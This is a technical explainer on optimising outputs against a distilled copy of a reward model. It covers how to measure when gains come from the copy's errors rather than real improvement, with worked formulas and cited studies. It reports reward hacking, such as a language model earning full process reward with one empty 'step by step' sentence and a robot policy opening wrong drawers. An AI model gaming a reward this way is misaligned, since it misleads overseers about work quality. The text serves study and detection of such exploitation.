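# Gradient ascent on a distilled copy of a reward model: when it exploits the copy's errors, and how to detect it

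## Reward models, their distilled surrogates, and gradient ascent on inputs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output, such as an answer or an image, and returns a numerical score for the output's quality. Developers use reward models to choose between outputs, filter training data and train other models to score higher. Many of the more accurate reward models are slow, and some compute their scores in ways that can't be differentiated. Engineers therefore often train a second, faster network to imitate the first, and then optimise outputs to raise the second network's score.

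The distilled copy has errors, so when an optimiser finds outputs that score higher on it, they may be better by the original reward model's standard, or they may be outputs that the copy scores too highly. The copy's score alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. Labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number.

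To get from pairs to scores, the team used a formula from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average over all pairs of

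−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is large when the model scores the rejected output higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred output's score rises above the rejected output's. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the formulas can omit it.

### Why people replace a reward model with a cheaper one

The most obvious reason to distill a reward model is cost. *RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative and generative types. A discriminative model computes a score directly with a final linear layer. A generative model writes a judgement in words, and software then extracts the score from the text (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025). The most common generative type is a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

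A reward model that reasons generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per verdict, which takes orders of magnitude more compute than a one-token score, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Reasoning improved the accuracy of their own 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 77.6 across three reward-model benchmarks when it gave its verdict in the first token and 84.2 when it reasoned first. The advantage lies in hard cases; on easy ones, they found that existing scalar models did better than reasoning models. A training run can need millions of scores, and a trained copy is an attempt to produce them with the slow model's accuracy at the fast model's speed.

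Gradient ascent also requires the derivative of the score, which is how much the score would change if each number in the output moved slightly. A written verdict doesn't provide this, because the judge picks its words from a fixed list. A tiny change to an image usually leaves the verdict as it was and occasionally flips a word, so the score is flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps. Scores that come from yes/no questions about an image, or from an automatic caption, have the same defect. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) trained a differentiable stand-in for both kinds of score, which also saves memory by working on compressed images.

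You can estimate a gradient without a surrogate by changing each input number slightly, one at a time, and running the scorer again after each change. Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* that this takes many queries. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains nearly 800,000 numbers, so one step would need about that many calls. Where the score is flat, most of those calls would return the same score.

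Engineers have met the same problem outside AI training. In protein or materials design, the true evaluation may be a laboratory experiment. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a field in which researchers fit a neural network to past results, then use it to search for designs with high predicted scores.

### Surrogate, exact model and intended goal

Call the original scoring model the exact model, and write its score for an output x as R(x). The word "exact" describes its role as the thing that the copy imitates; an exact model can be quite wrong about quality. Call the cheap copy the surrogate, with score S(x). The surrogate error is the difference between them:

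E(x) = S(x) − R(x)

The error is positive where the surrogate overrates an output and negative where it underrates one. The exact model itself only approximates the intended goal, which is what people actually want from the output.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for feedback training that contains all three levels. The intended goal is human preference, which the paper treats as a function that nobody observes directly. Large language models prompted to compare pairs of answers replace human annotators at about a fiftieth of the cost. A smaller "surrogate reward model" then learns from their choices. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%). To reproduce human inconsistency, the team pooled 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their choices at random,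 so the surrogate's training labels were noisy.

The exact reward model can misrepresent the intended goal, and the surrogate can misrepresent the exact model; either can happen without the other. Anyone who can run the exact model can measure the surrogate's error, E, on any output, but measuring how far the exact model is from the intended goal takes human judgement. Since S = R + E, any rise in the surrogate's score, S, equals the change in the exact score, R, plus the change in E.

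### Three ways to distil a scorer

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. For scorers it commonly takes one of three forms.

**Regression on scores.** The engineer runs the exact model on N outputs and fits the surrogate to the results by minimising the mean squared error:

(1/N) Σ (S(xᵢ) − R(xᵢ))²

Kim and colleagues describe this as the prevalent method. The surrogate has the same units as the exact model, so E can be interpreted directly. Momeni and colleagues instead fit differences between neighbouring points a and b. Their loss penalises the size of (S(a) − S(b)) − (R(a) − R(b)), so a constant offset between S and R cancels out. They show that when the points are close together, minimising this loss aligns the surrogate's gradient with that of the function it imitates. This is more useful for gradient-based optimisation than correct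 absolute values.

**Learning from ranked pairs.** The exact model picks the better of two outputs, and the surrogate trains on these picks with the Bradley–Terry loss, as if they came from people. This suits judges that give preferences but not scores. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes language-model judges as a widely used source of such labels. Its experiments train a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 pairs, once with GPT-4's labels and once with labels from a cheaper set of automatically written programs.

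**Matching preference probabilities.** A ranking alone doesn't show how strongly one answer is preferred. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept this information by using soft labels, such as 0.6 to 0.4. They asked a large PaLM 2 model which of two answers was better and took the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". Because the order of the answers affected the verdict, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, which they note is a form of distillation. Where the exact model gives numerical scores, the engineer can compute the label as σ(R(a) − R(b)); *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) mentions using a reward function this way.

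The loss for a soft label p is the cross-entropy:

−p log σ(S(a) − S(b)) − (1 − p) log σ(S(b) − S(a))

The loss is lowest when σ(S(a) − S(b)) equals p, so the gap S(a) − S(b) is log(p / (1 − p)), or about 0.41 for p = 0.6. This gives the surrogate a specific target gap, which a plain ranking does not provide.

### Pairwise training leaves the scale loose

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a single score has no meaning by itself, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) observes. The InstructGPT team set this arbitrary constant by shifting their reward model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

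The unit of reward is also arbitrary. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum, multiplying the weights and the "temperature" (a number for how random the choices are) by the same constant leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The standard loss effectively sets the temperature to 1, so the size of the scores reflects how consistent the labels are.

If the exact model always ranks a given pair the same way, the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the scale of the surrogate's scores. Once the surrogate ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss. The scale then depends on when training stopped and on how strongly the engineer penalised large weights. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Bradley–Terry loss for its image scorer because the loss can keep widening the margin between two images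 even when both scores should stay near their annotated values.

A surrogate trained on rankings can distort R in ways other than stretching it. A surrogate equal to the cube of R would rank every pair correctly, but nearly every improvement would differ in size from the same improvement under R. For a surrogate trained this way, S − R is therefore usable only after both scores are on a common scale, for instance by fitting one to the other on held-out outputs. Soft labels of the form σ(R(a) − R(b)) work better, because a surrogate that matches them has the same unit as R and can differ from it only by a constant.

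### The ascent rule

With a differentiable surrogate in hand, the optimiser repeats one update:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η∇S(x(t))

Here x(t) is the output after t steps, written as a list of numbers. The gradient ∇S(x(t)) gives the rate at which the surrogate's score changes with each of those numbers, and η is a small positive step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does when training a network, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The rule does not include R. For small η, one step raises S by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient.

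In the version Kim and colleagues describe, the optimiser takes a fixed number of steps and returns the last point as its candidate. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) starts the ascent from the best design in the training data. Typical settings are those in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024), which rescaled the data and then used 200 steps with η = 0.001 on continuous designs and 100 steps with η = 0.1 on discrete ones.

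Gradient ascent needs continuous inputs, so it can't run directly on discrete outputs such as text or protein sequences. The same paper replaces each discrete design with real-valued logits, which define a probability for every possible symbol, and runs the ascent on those. The optimized logits must then be converted back into symbols, and the resulting sequence may get a different score from the surrogate than the logits did.

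A frozen surrogate stays fixed during optimization, while a refreshed one is trained further on exact scores of the newest outputs. Momeni and colleagues test a form of refreshing that samples points around the current position at every iteration, evaluates them exactly and retrains the surrogate.

### One input, a generator's weights, or the best of many samples

The rule above changes a single output and leaves every model unchanged. It does not keep the output close to what a person or a generator would ordinarily produce unless the engineer adds a constraint.

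An engineer can instead adjust the model that makes the outputs. Suppose a generator G with weights θ turns random noise z into an output. The update becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η∇_θ S(G_θ(z))

averaged over many prompts and noise samples. By the chain rule, this gradient is the surrogate's gradient at the output, carried back through the generator's layers. The change is lasting, since it affects everything the generator makes afterwards. Sampling discrete words blocks this path in language models, so developers there usually turn to reinforcement learning, which needs the surrogate's scores and not its gradient. Lee and colleagues describe a difficulty with training a generator on a fixed reward model: the reward model learned from the original generator's outputs and goes "stale" as the new outputs drift away from them.

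Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the generator, scores them with the surrogate S, and returns the one with the highest score. It uses no gradients and no training. Dubois and colleagues used n = 1024. The method can only find outputs that the generator already produces, which limits how far it can stray. But it still searches for high scores on S, so it can select an output because S scores it far too high.

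### Z-Reward, a slow judge distilled into a fast scorer

The image scorer built by Jin and colleagues at Alibaba and Nankai University is a current example of the whole arrangement. Their exact model is a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model. Given a prompt and an image, it reasons in writing about one aspect at a time: how well the image fits the prompt, realism, aesthetics or physical plausibility. It then assigns a probability to each mark on a five-level scale, and the score is the probability-weighted average of the marks.

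The surrogate has 9 billion parameters and writes no reasoning. It learns to reproduce the larger model's probabilities over the marks by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Like regression on scores, this preserves the original's scale, but the target is a whole distribution.

On held-out pairs of images, the large model picked the image people preferred 89.6% of the time and the surrogate 88.6%. Size and reasoning alone do not explain these results. A 9-billion-parameter model that the team trained to reason for itself reached 84.0%. It needed about 750 tokens per verdict, while the surrogate needed one. Fine-tuning the same base model directly on human scores, without reasoning, gave 74.6%.

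The team then used the surrogate's gradient to tune an image generator's weights, passing it back through the steps that turn noise into a picture. Over 10,000 iterations, the surrogate's scores rose on all four aspects. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, annotators preferred the tuned generator's images to the untuned generator's by a net 41.3% (the share of wins minus the share of losses).

That is good evidence of progress towards the intended goal because it came from people. However, Jin and colleagues report no scores from the 27-billion-parameter model for the tuned generator's images, so it is unknown how much of the rise in the surrogate's scores that model would confirm. The two accuracy figures don't resolve this, because both measure agreement with people. Two scorers with those error rates could disagree on as few as 1% of the test pairs or as many as 22%, depending on how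 much their errors overlap. The test pairs also predate the optimisation, so they include none of the tuned generator's images.

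## What counts as exploitation and what counts as genuine improvement

Write x₀ for the output at the start of a run and x_T for the output after T steps. Since S = R + E,

S(x_T) − S(x₀) = [R(x_T) − R(x₀)] + [E(x_T) − E(x₀)]

The left side is the claimed gain. The first bracket is the exact gain, and the second is the rise in the surrogate error. The equation is true by arithmetic, so it holds for single outputs and for averages over many outputs, however good or bad the two models are.

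The realised fraction is the exact gain divided by the claimed gain, with both scores on the same scale. It equals 1 when the surrogate error stays the same, goes above 1 if the error falls, and goes below 0 if the output's exact score falls. For a batch of runs, dividing the mean exact gain by the mean claimed gain is safer, because a single run with a claimed gain near zero can produce a very large ratio.

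Numerical optimisers have used a similar ratio for decades. A trust-region method builds a simple model of a function, takes a step that the model predicts will reduce the function, and divides the actual reduction by the predicted one. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) explains that a ratio near one indicates good agreement and a ratio near zero indicates a poor model. If the ratio is too low, the method shrinks the region in which it uses the model and tries again. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to learned surrogates. Because the realised fraction covers the whole run instead of a single step, good early steps can hide bad later ones. If the first 50 steps achieve all 3 points of their predicted gain and the next 50 achieve none of their predicted 1 point, the realised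 fraction is still 0.75.

Optimisation exploits the copy when it systematically increases the amount by which the copy's score exceeds the original reward model's score, so that some or all of the gain measured by the copy does not appear in the original's score. Genuine improvement is the gain in the original's score, and a single run can produce both.

### Four outcomes with the same claimed gain

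In these invented examples, both models score the starting output at 5, and the surrogate scores the final output at 9.

| Outcome | Final surrogate score | Final exact score | Exact gain | Rise in error | Realised fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gain | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial gain | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| No gain | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss | 9 | 3 | −2 | 6 | −0.5 |

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the reference. When training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the median score from the larger reward model fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

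Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found almost no gain in correct answers. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics using a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. Both teams used reinforcement learning rather than gradient ascent on outputs, but the same arithmetic applies.

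### Which outcomes deserve the name

Most writers call exploitation "reward hacking", but they draw the line between it and genuine improvement in different places. Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as hacked only if its true reward is lower than that of the policy the designer started with. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions or outputs.) They argue that a definition needs a threshold because a mediocre result need not be a hacked one. Below their threshold, the designer might have done better to skip the optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also requires the true reward to get worse.

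Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when over-optimising it harms that goal.

Other definitions can also cover partial gains, where true utility rises but by less than the predicted reward suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines hacking as reaching high predicted reward without "correspondingly high true utility". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation as the gap between the optimised model's score and a reference model's score.

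*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines hackability as a property of two reward functions rather than of a run. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. The reward ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, but the owner prefers the clean bedroom and kitchen.

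Almost any surrogate is exploitable by this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions avoid reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same test to learned models of how an environment responds to actions, and finds that reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. But the optimiser may never reach the policies where a reversal occurs, and Skalse and colleagues note that being hackable is far from a guarantee of being hacked.

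A definition based on the rise in error counts a run with no real gain as exploitation. This seems right, since all of the gain in score was error. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, that run would not count as exploitation, because the output is no worse than before. Their threshold is useful for deciding whether to keep an output, but an engineer also needs to know whether to believe the output's score.

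### A better output with an inflated score

Partial gain is the hardest case to classify. The exact score rose from 5 to 7, so someone who only wants a better output has no reason to complain. It seems harsh to call this run exploitation when we use the same word for a run that made the output worse.

Still, the surrogate's estimate of the gain was twice the actual gain. This matters whenever someone uses the estimate, for example to compare two optimisers or decide whether to run another thousand steps. An optimiser with an estimated gain of 4 points and an actual gain of 2 would look better than one whose estimated and actual gains are both 3.

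An average partial gain can also hide outputs that got worse. Suppose the copy's score rises by 4 points for each of ten outputs. If the exact gain is 2 for every output, the mean exact gain is 2. The mean is also 2 if six outputs gain the full 4 and the other four each lose 1.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found both genuine improvement and exploitation in robot training. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images. They then used the simulator's record to check what the robot had done. In the terms used here, Robometer is the surrogate and the simulator is the exact model. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot failed by opening a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points.

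Robometer's score is a probability of success, so it can be compared with the success rate. Its mean rose by 0.137 and the success rate rose by 0.102, a realised fraction of about 0.74. That fraction looks fairly good, and the shortfall of 0.035 is about the size of the uncertainty in either figure. However, wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% of attempts to 25%, which would be hard to detect from these averages.

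It makes sense to count a partial gain as exploitation when the true gain is systematically smaller than the surrogate predicts, and to report separately whether the output improved. If it did, the engineer can keep the output and discard the surrogate's estimate of the gain.

Splitting a gain into exploitation and genuine improvement is risky without the exact model. Tiwari and colleagues tried it by rephrasing the trained model's solutions while keeping the mathematics the same. On held-out problems, training had raised the mean reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from a larger version of the reward model by only 0.02 on average, so the rewording itself probably did little damage. But the remaining 57%, the "content" share, was not all genuine improvement,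 given how few answers were correct on the training problems. It still included gains from errors that rephrasing did not remove.

### An overfitted surrogate and an overfitted input

A surrogate overfits when its weights fit chance patterns in its training data, so it does better on those examples than on new ones from the same source. Engineers check for this with held-out examples. Gradient ascent changes the input instead of the weights, and can fit the input to the surrogate's errors, including errors that held-out examples never revealed.

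A surrogate could be exactly right except on one output in a million, which it overrates by 10 points. Its mean squared error on fresh samples would be 0.0001, which would pass any ordinary test. But if an optimiser reached that output, the surrogate would overstate the gain by 10 points.

A model can be accurate on average even though it has learned the region around the optimum poorly. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theorems that show this for functions that are "PAC learnable", which roughly means that a reasonable number of samples is enough to predict fresh samples well. One theorem concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1 that are PAC learnable and easy to minimise for anyone who can evaluate them freely. Yet no algorithm that sees only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a value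 meaningfully closer than 1/2 to the minimum.

These theorems show that good predictions don't guarantee good optimisation, but not that the surrogate error must rise. Qian and colleagues propose requiring accuracy only at the points that the optimiser visits. They prove that accurate gradients along the path are enough for projected gradient descent on convex functions.

Robometer shows the same problem in practice. Before training, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. It did so only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, which is barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were of other kinds that were easier to tell from successes.

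*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* runs gradient ascent from training designs to find "adversarial" inputs that the surrogate may badly overrate, then trains the surrogate to score them lower. Too much of this training can make the surrogate underrate ordinary designs.

### Differences of scale, and faults in the exact model

If S = R + 3 everywhere, the surrogate error is always 3, so the offset does no harm. If S = 2R, an exact gain of 4 produces a claimed gain of 8, so the realised fraction is 0.5 even though the two models rank every pair of outputs the same way.

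More generally, suppose S = h(R), where h is strictly increasing. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* proves that S and R then have the same best output, however wrong the surrogate's values are. Gradient ascent on S also moves in the same direction as gradient ascent on R, because ∇S = h′(R)∇R and h′ is never negative.

The same paper tested how much the size of the errors matters, using surrogates from five training methods with eight random seeds each. It compared each surrogate's squared error on high-scoring designs left out of training with the quality of the designs found using it. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if lower error always meant a better design, was 0.23 on a robot-design task and −0.24 on a DNA-sequence task. A measure of how well each surrogate picked out the top designs correlated more strongly with design quality, at 0.64 and 0.52.

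A difference in scale alone should not count as exploitation. The engineer can remove it by fitting one score to the other on outputs that did not come from the run. In the partial-gain example, a conversion fitted to the run's own outputs would treat each surrogate point above 5 as half an exact point, which would hide the exploitation.

Gaming the exact reward model is a separate failure because it can happen without any surrogate error. When Tiwari and colleagues trained on a different process reward model, the language model ended up writing a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. A perfect surrogate of that reward model would also give the sentence 1.0.

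### What makes a rise in error systematic

One objection to this definition is that almost every run on an imperfect surrogate might count as exploitation. A high S can come from a high R or a high E, and the search favours both. Any search for high surrogate scores will therefore tend to raise the error, an effect related to what statisticians call the optimiser's curse.

That is largely true, but it does little harm if people also report the size of the effect. Suppose that across 100 runs the mean claimed gain is 4, and the rise in error has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the mean rise is 0.05, so the rise is probably systematic, but the realised fraction is 0.975 and few people would care. A rise of 0.5 in a single run would be almost no evidence of a systematic effect, because rises of that size are common by chance.

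Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors speed up improvement in the true reward, so a rise in error doesn't always mean the surrogate is a bad guide.

The error might also rise only because the outputs have become unfamiliar. To check, an engineer can change the same starting outputs by the same amount in random directions. If the error rises as much with random changes, the surrogate overrates unfamiliar outputs in general, and following its gradient has added no further error. If the error rises more under gradient ascent, the extra rise comes from following the gradient.

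When it is practical to optimise the exact model directly, a second control is to do so with the same starting point, optimiser and budget. Luo and colleagues ran this control using the simulator's record of task completion as the reward. Success rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the noise. Training on Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than this control (p = 0.008), so the extra failures came from the reward rather than from training itself.

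This control is less suitable as a baseline for the surrogate error. In the control runs, Robometer's mean score rose by 0.062 and the success rate by 0.139, so the error fell by 0.077. This is unsurprising, since searching for high R selects for outputs that the surrogate underrates. Subtracting this negative change from the rise in the Robometer runs would make the exploitation look larger than it was.

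### Errors that were there from the start

Some definitions of hacking depend only on the size of the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says that hacking occurs when the proxy reward far exceeds the true one for some state and action. But ascent may not have caused that error. Suppose the surrogate scores a starting output at 8 and the exact model scores it at 5, and after the run the scores are 10 and 7. The surrogate still overrates the output by 3, but both scores rose by 2, so the improvement is real and the optimiser did not exploit the error.

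Cases where the surrogate scores the starting output too low are harder to classify. If the surrogate starts at 5 and the exact score at 8, and both end at 9, the claimed gain is 4 and the exact gain is 1. The surrogate's error has risen from −3 to 0, yet its final score is correct. If the surrogate has no overall bias, such cases should roughly cancel those where it started too high, across many starting outputs chosen without looking at either score. They won't cancel if the engineer picks the outputs with the lowest surrogate scores, because that selects outputs the surrogate underrates. Even a harmless optimiser could then appear to exploit the surrogate.

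## Why gradient ascent tends to raise the surrogate's error

*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that optimisers naturally drift towards regions where the learned model overestimates performance. A short calculation shows why gradient ascent tends to do this and when it does not.

### How one step changes each score

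One step of ascent changes the output by η∇S. Since S = R + E, the surrogate's gradient is the sum of two others:

∇S = ∇R + ∇E

Every step therefore goes partly in the direction that raises the exact score fastest and partly in the direction that raises the error fastest.

For a small step, the change in a smooth function is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the two directions broadly agree, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other.) This gives

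ΔR ≈ η(|∇R|² + ∇R·∇E)

ΔE ≈ η(|∇E|² + ∇R·∇E)

The term |∇R|² is the squared length of the exact model's gradient, and an optimiser climbing R directly would gain η times this amount. The term |∇E|² is the squared length of the error's gradient. The error tends to rise because this term is positive wherever the error has a slope, whatever the slope's direction. The shared term ∇R·∇E shifts both changes by the same amount, upward when the two gradients agree and downward when they oppose each other.

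Gradient ascent on the reward model R with step size η would change the surrogate's error E by η∇R·∇E. Following the surrogate's gradient instead adds η|∇E|² to that change. A step in a random direction would not change the error on average.

If the two gradients are at right angles, both scores rise, and the realised fraction for the step is |∇R|² / (|∇R|² + |∇E|²), which is 0.5 when the gradients have the same length. At any angle, the error must rise when |∇E| is larger than |∇R|, because the shared term can subtract at most |∇R||∇E|, which is less than |∇E|². Likewise, the exact score must rise when |∇R| is larger. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies agents that plan with learned models of their surroundings, derives the matching limit on the angle between the true and the learned gradient. If the error's gradient is half as long as the exact model's, the surrogate's gradient is at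 most 30 degrees from the exact model's.

A small ascent step can lower the exact score or the error only if their gradients point against each other, and it can lower only the one with the shorter gradient. Both can't fall in the same step because the two changes add up to η|∇S|², which is never negative.

The error can fall, for example when the surrogate understates differences in the exact score. If S = 0.8R, then E = −0.2R, and each step changes the error by η(0.04 − 0.2)|∇R|², which is negative. The exact score rises more than the surrogate's, giving a realised fraction of 1.25.

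Without such a systematic link, the shared term is usually small, because two unrelated directions in n dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is 10,000. At that size, the error could fall only if its gradient were less than about a hundredth as long as the exact model's.

As the output approaches a peak of R, ∇R shrinks towards zero, but ∇E need not vanish there. Early steps can therefore mostly raise R and later ones mostly raise E, even though the surrogate hasn't changed.

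These formulas ignore curvature, so they hold only for small steps. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, state a condition that allows for it. They minimise a cost, so the signs here are reversed. The exact score is certain to rise if ∇R·∇S is positive and

η < 2∇R·∇S / (L|∇S|²)

where L is an upper limit on how quickly the exact model's gradient changes from place to place. They also show how much a misdirected gradient costs. With the best step size, the gain that this condition guarantees is cos²θ times what the exact gradient would guarantee, where θ is the angle between ∇R and ∇S. A cosine of 0.7 therefore keeps about half of the guaranteed gain. This applies to a single step from a single point, and L is usually unknown.

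### Accurate scores can have inaccurate slopes

Distillation usually fits the surrogate to the exact model's scores, but ascent uses only the surrogate's slope. A small error in the scores can hide a large error in the slope. Take

E(x) = 0.01·sin(1000x)

This error never exceeds 0.01 in size. Its slope is 10·cos(1000x), which ranges from −10 to 10. If R(x) = x, the exact slope is 1 everywhere, while the surrogate's slope varies from −9 to 11 and changes sign every few thousandths of a unit.

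If the steps are small enough to follow the ripples, ascent from x = 0 stops at the top of the first ripple, near x = 0.0017. By then the surrogate's score has risen by 0.0116 and the exact score by 0.0017, so the realised fraction is about 0.14. Stopping there is a bigger problem than the low fraction, because R would have kept rising with x.

The ripples can't inflate the score much, though. The error stays between −0.01 and 0.01 everywhere, so no run can raise it by more than 0.02. A small limit on the error across all possible outputs would prevent large exploitation of the surrogate, but held-out tests don't establish one, and a steep error can keep growing once the search moves beyond the training data.

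Momeni and colleagues train on differences between neighbouring points, which targets the slope directly, but gradients are hard to learn from little data. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) cut the training set for a four-dimensional test function from its full 8,000 points, and the surrogate's gradient error grew markedly.

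Kong and Fresca measured how accurately a surrogate predicted an objective and its gradient. The objective was to reduce the drag on three rotating cylinders in a flow, with a small penalty for sideways force. A flow simulator that was slow to run served as the exact model. The surrogate predicted the objective from nine force and rotation readings, and its predictions correlated with the simulator's at 0.9996 on held-out data. To check its gradient, they nudged each cylinder's rotation up and down in the simulator and compared the results with the surrogate's derivatives. Over 72 comparisons, the correlation was only 0.459.

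They attribute the difference to the inputs. The objective is easy to predict because it is calculated from the same forces that the surrogate receives. The flow's response to a change in rotation depends on the state of the wake, which the nine readings don't contain. When they fitted a simple control rule to this surrogate's gradient, the objective got 18% worse than with no control. The same kind of rule improved the objective by 16% when fitted to a second surrogate, which took the whole flow field as input and had a gradient correlation of about 0.94.

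### Many small errors add up along the gradient

The number of dimensions matters because ascent can change every coordinate at once. Suppose an output has 10,000 coordinates, and increasing any one of them by 1 changes the error by 0.001, upwards for some and downwards for others. Moving every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that raises the error then raises it by 0.1 in total.

If each move goes in the direction that raises the error, the contributions add up to 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the signs of the moves are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001. Aligning the moves therefore multiplies their effect by 100 without making them larger. With a million coordinates, the factor would be 1,000.

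This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tried to explain why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer with high confidence. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε.

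"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Moving each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered this way. Training it on altered digits cut this to 17.9%, but training it on digits with a fixed amount randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel left it at 86.2%. The paper's explanation is that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction.

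Ascent on a surrogate follows ∇S, which is only partly aligned with ∇E. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the moves have a combined length of 1 and the error's gradient has a length of 0.1. Suppose the exact model's gradient is at right angles to the error's and ten times as long. A move of length 1 along ∇S then raises the error by about 0.01, ten times what a random move typically does, but it raises the exact score by about 0.995, so the realised fraction is 0.99. If the exact model's gradient were also 0.1 long, the move would raise both the error and the exact score by about 0.07, and half of the claimed gain would be error. High dimension makes it easy for ascent to raise the error, but how much this matters depends on how steep R is at the same point.

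Researchers still dispute how well the linear argument explains adversarial examples in deep networks, which are linear only within small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an image to its altered version crossed many such regions, and tended to cross more than a line in a random direction did. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity as one explanation among several. The dispute matters less for gradient ascent because the optimiser recomputes the gradient at every step, so the slope has to hold only over one small step.

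### Why training data leave some directions unconstrained

A surrogate learns how the score changes in a given direction only if its training outputs vary in that direction. The simplest case is a linear surrogate, which multiplies each coordinate of an output by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient training changes the weights by adding multiples of the training outputs. If no training output has any component in some direction, the weights keep their random initial values in that direction.

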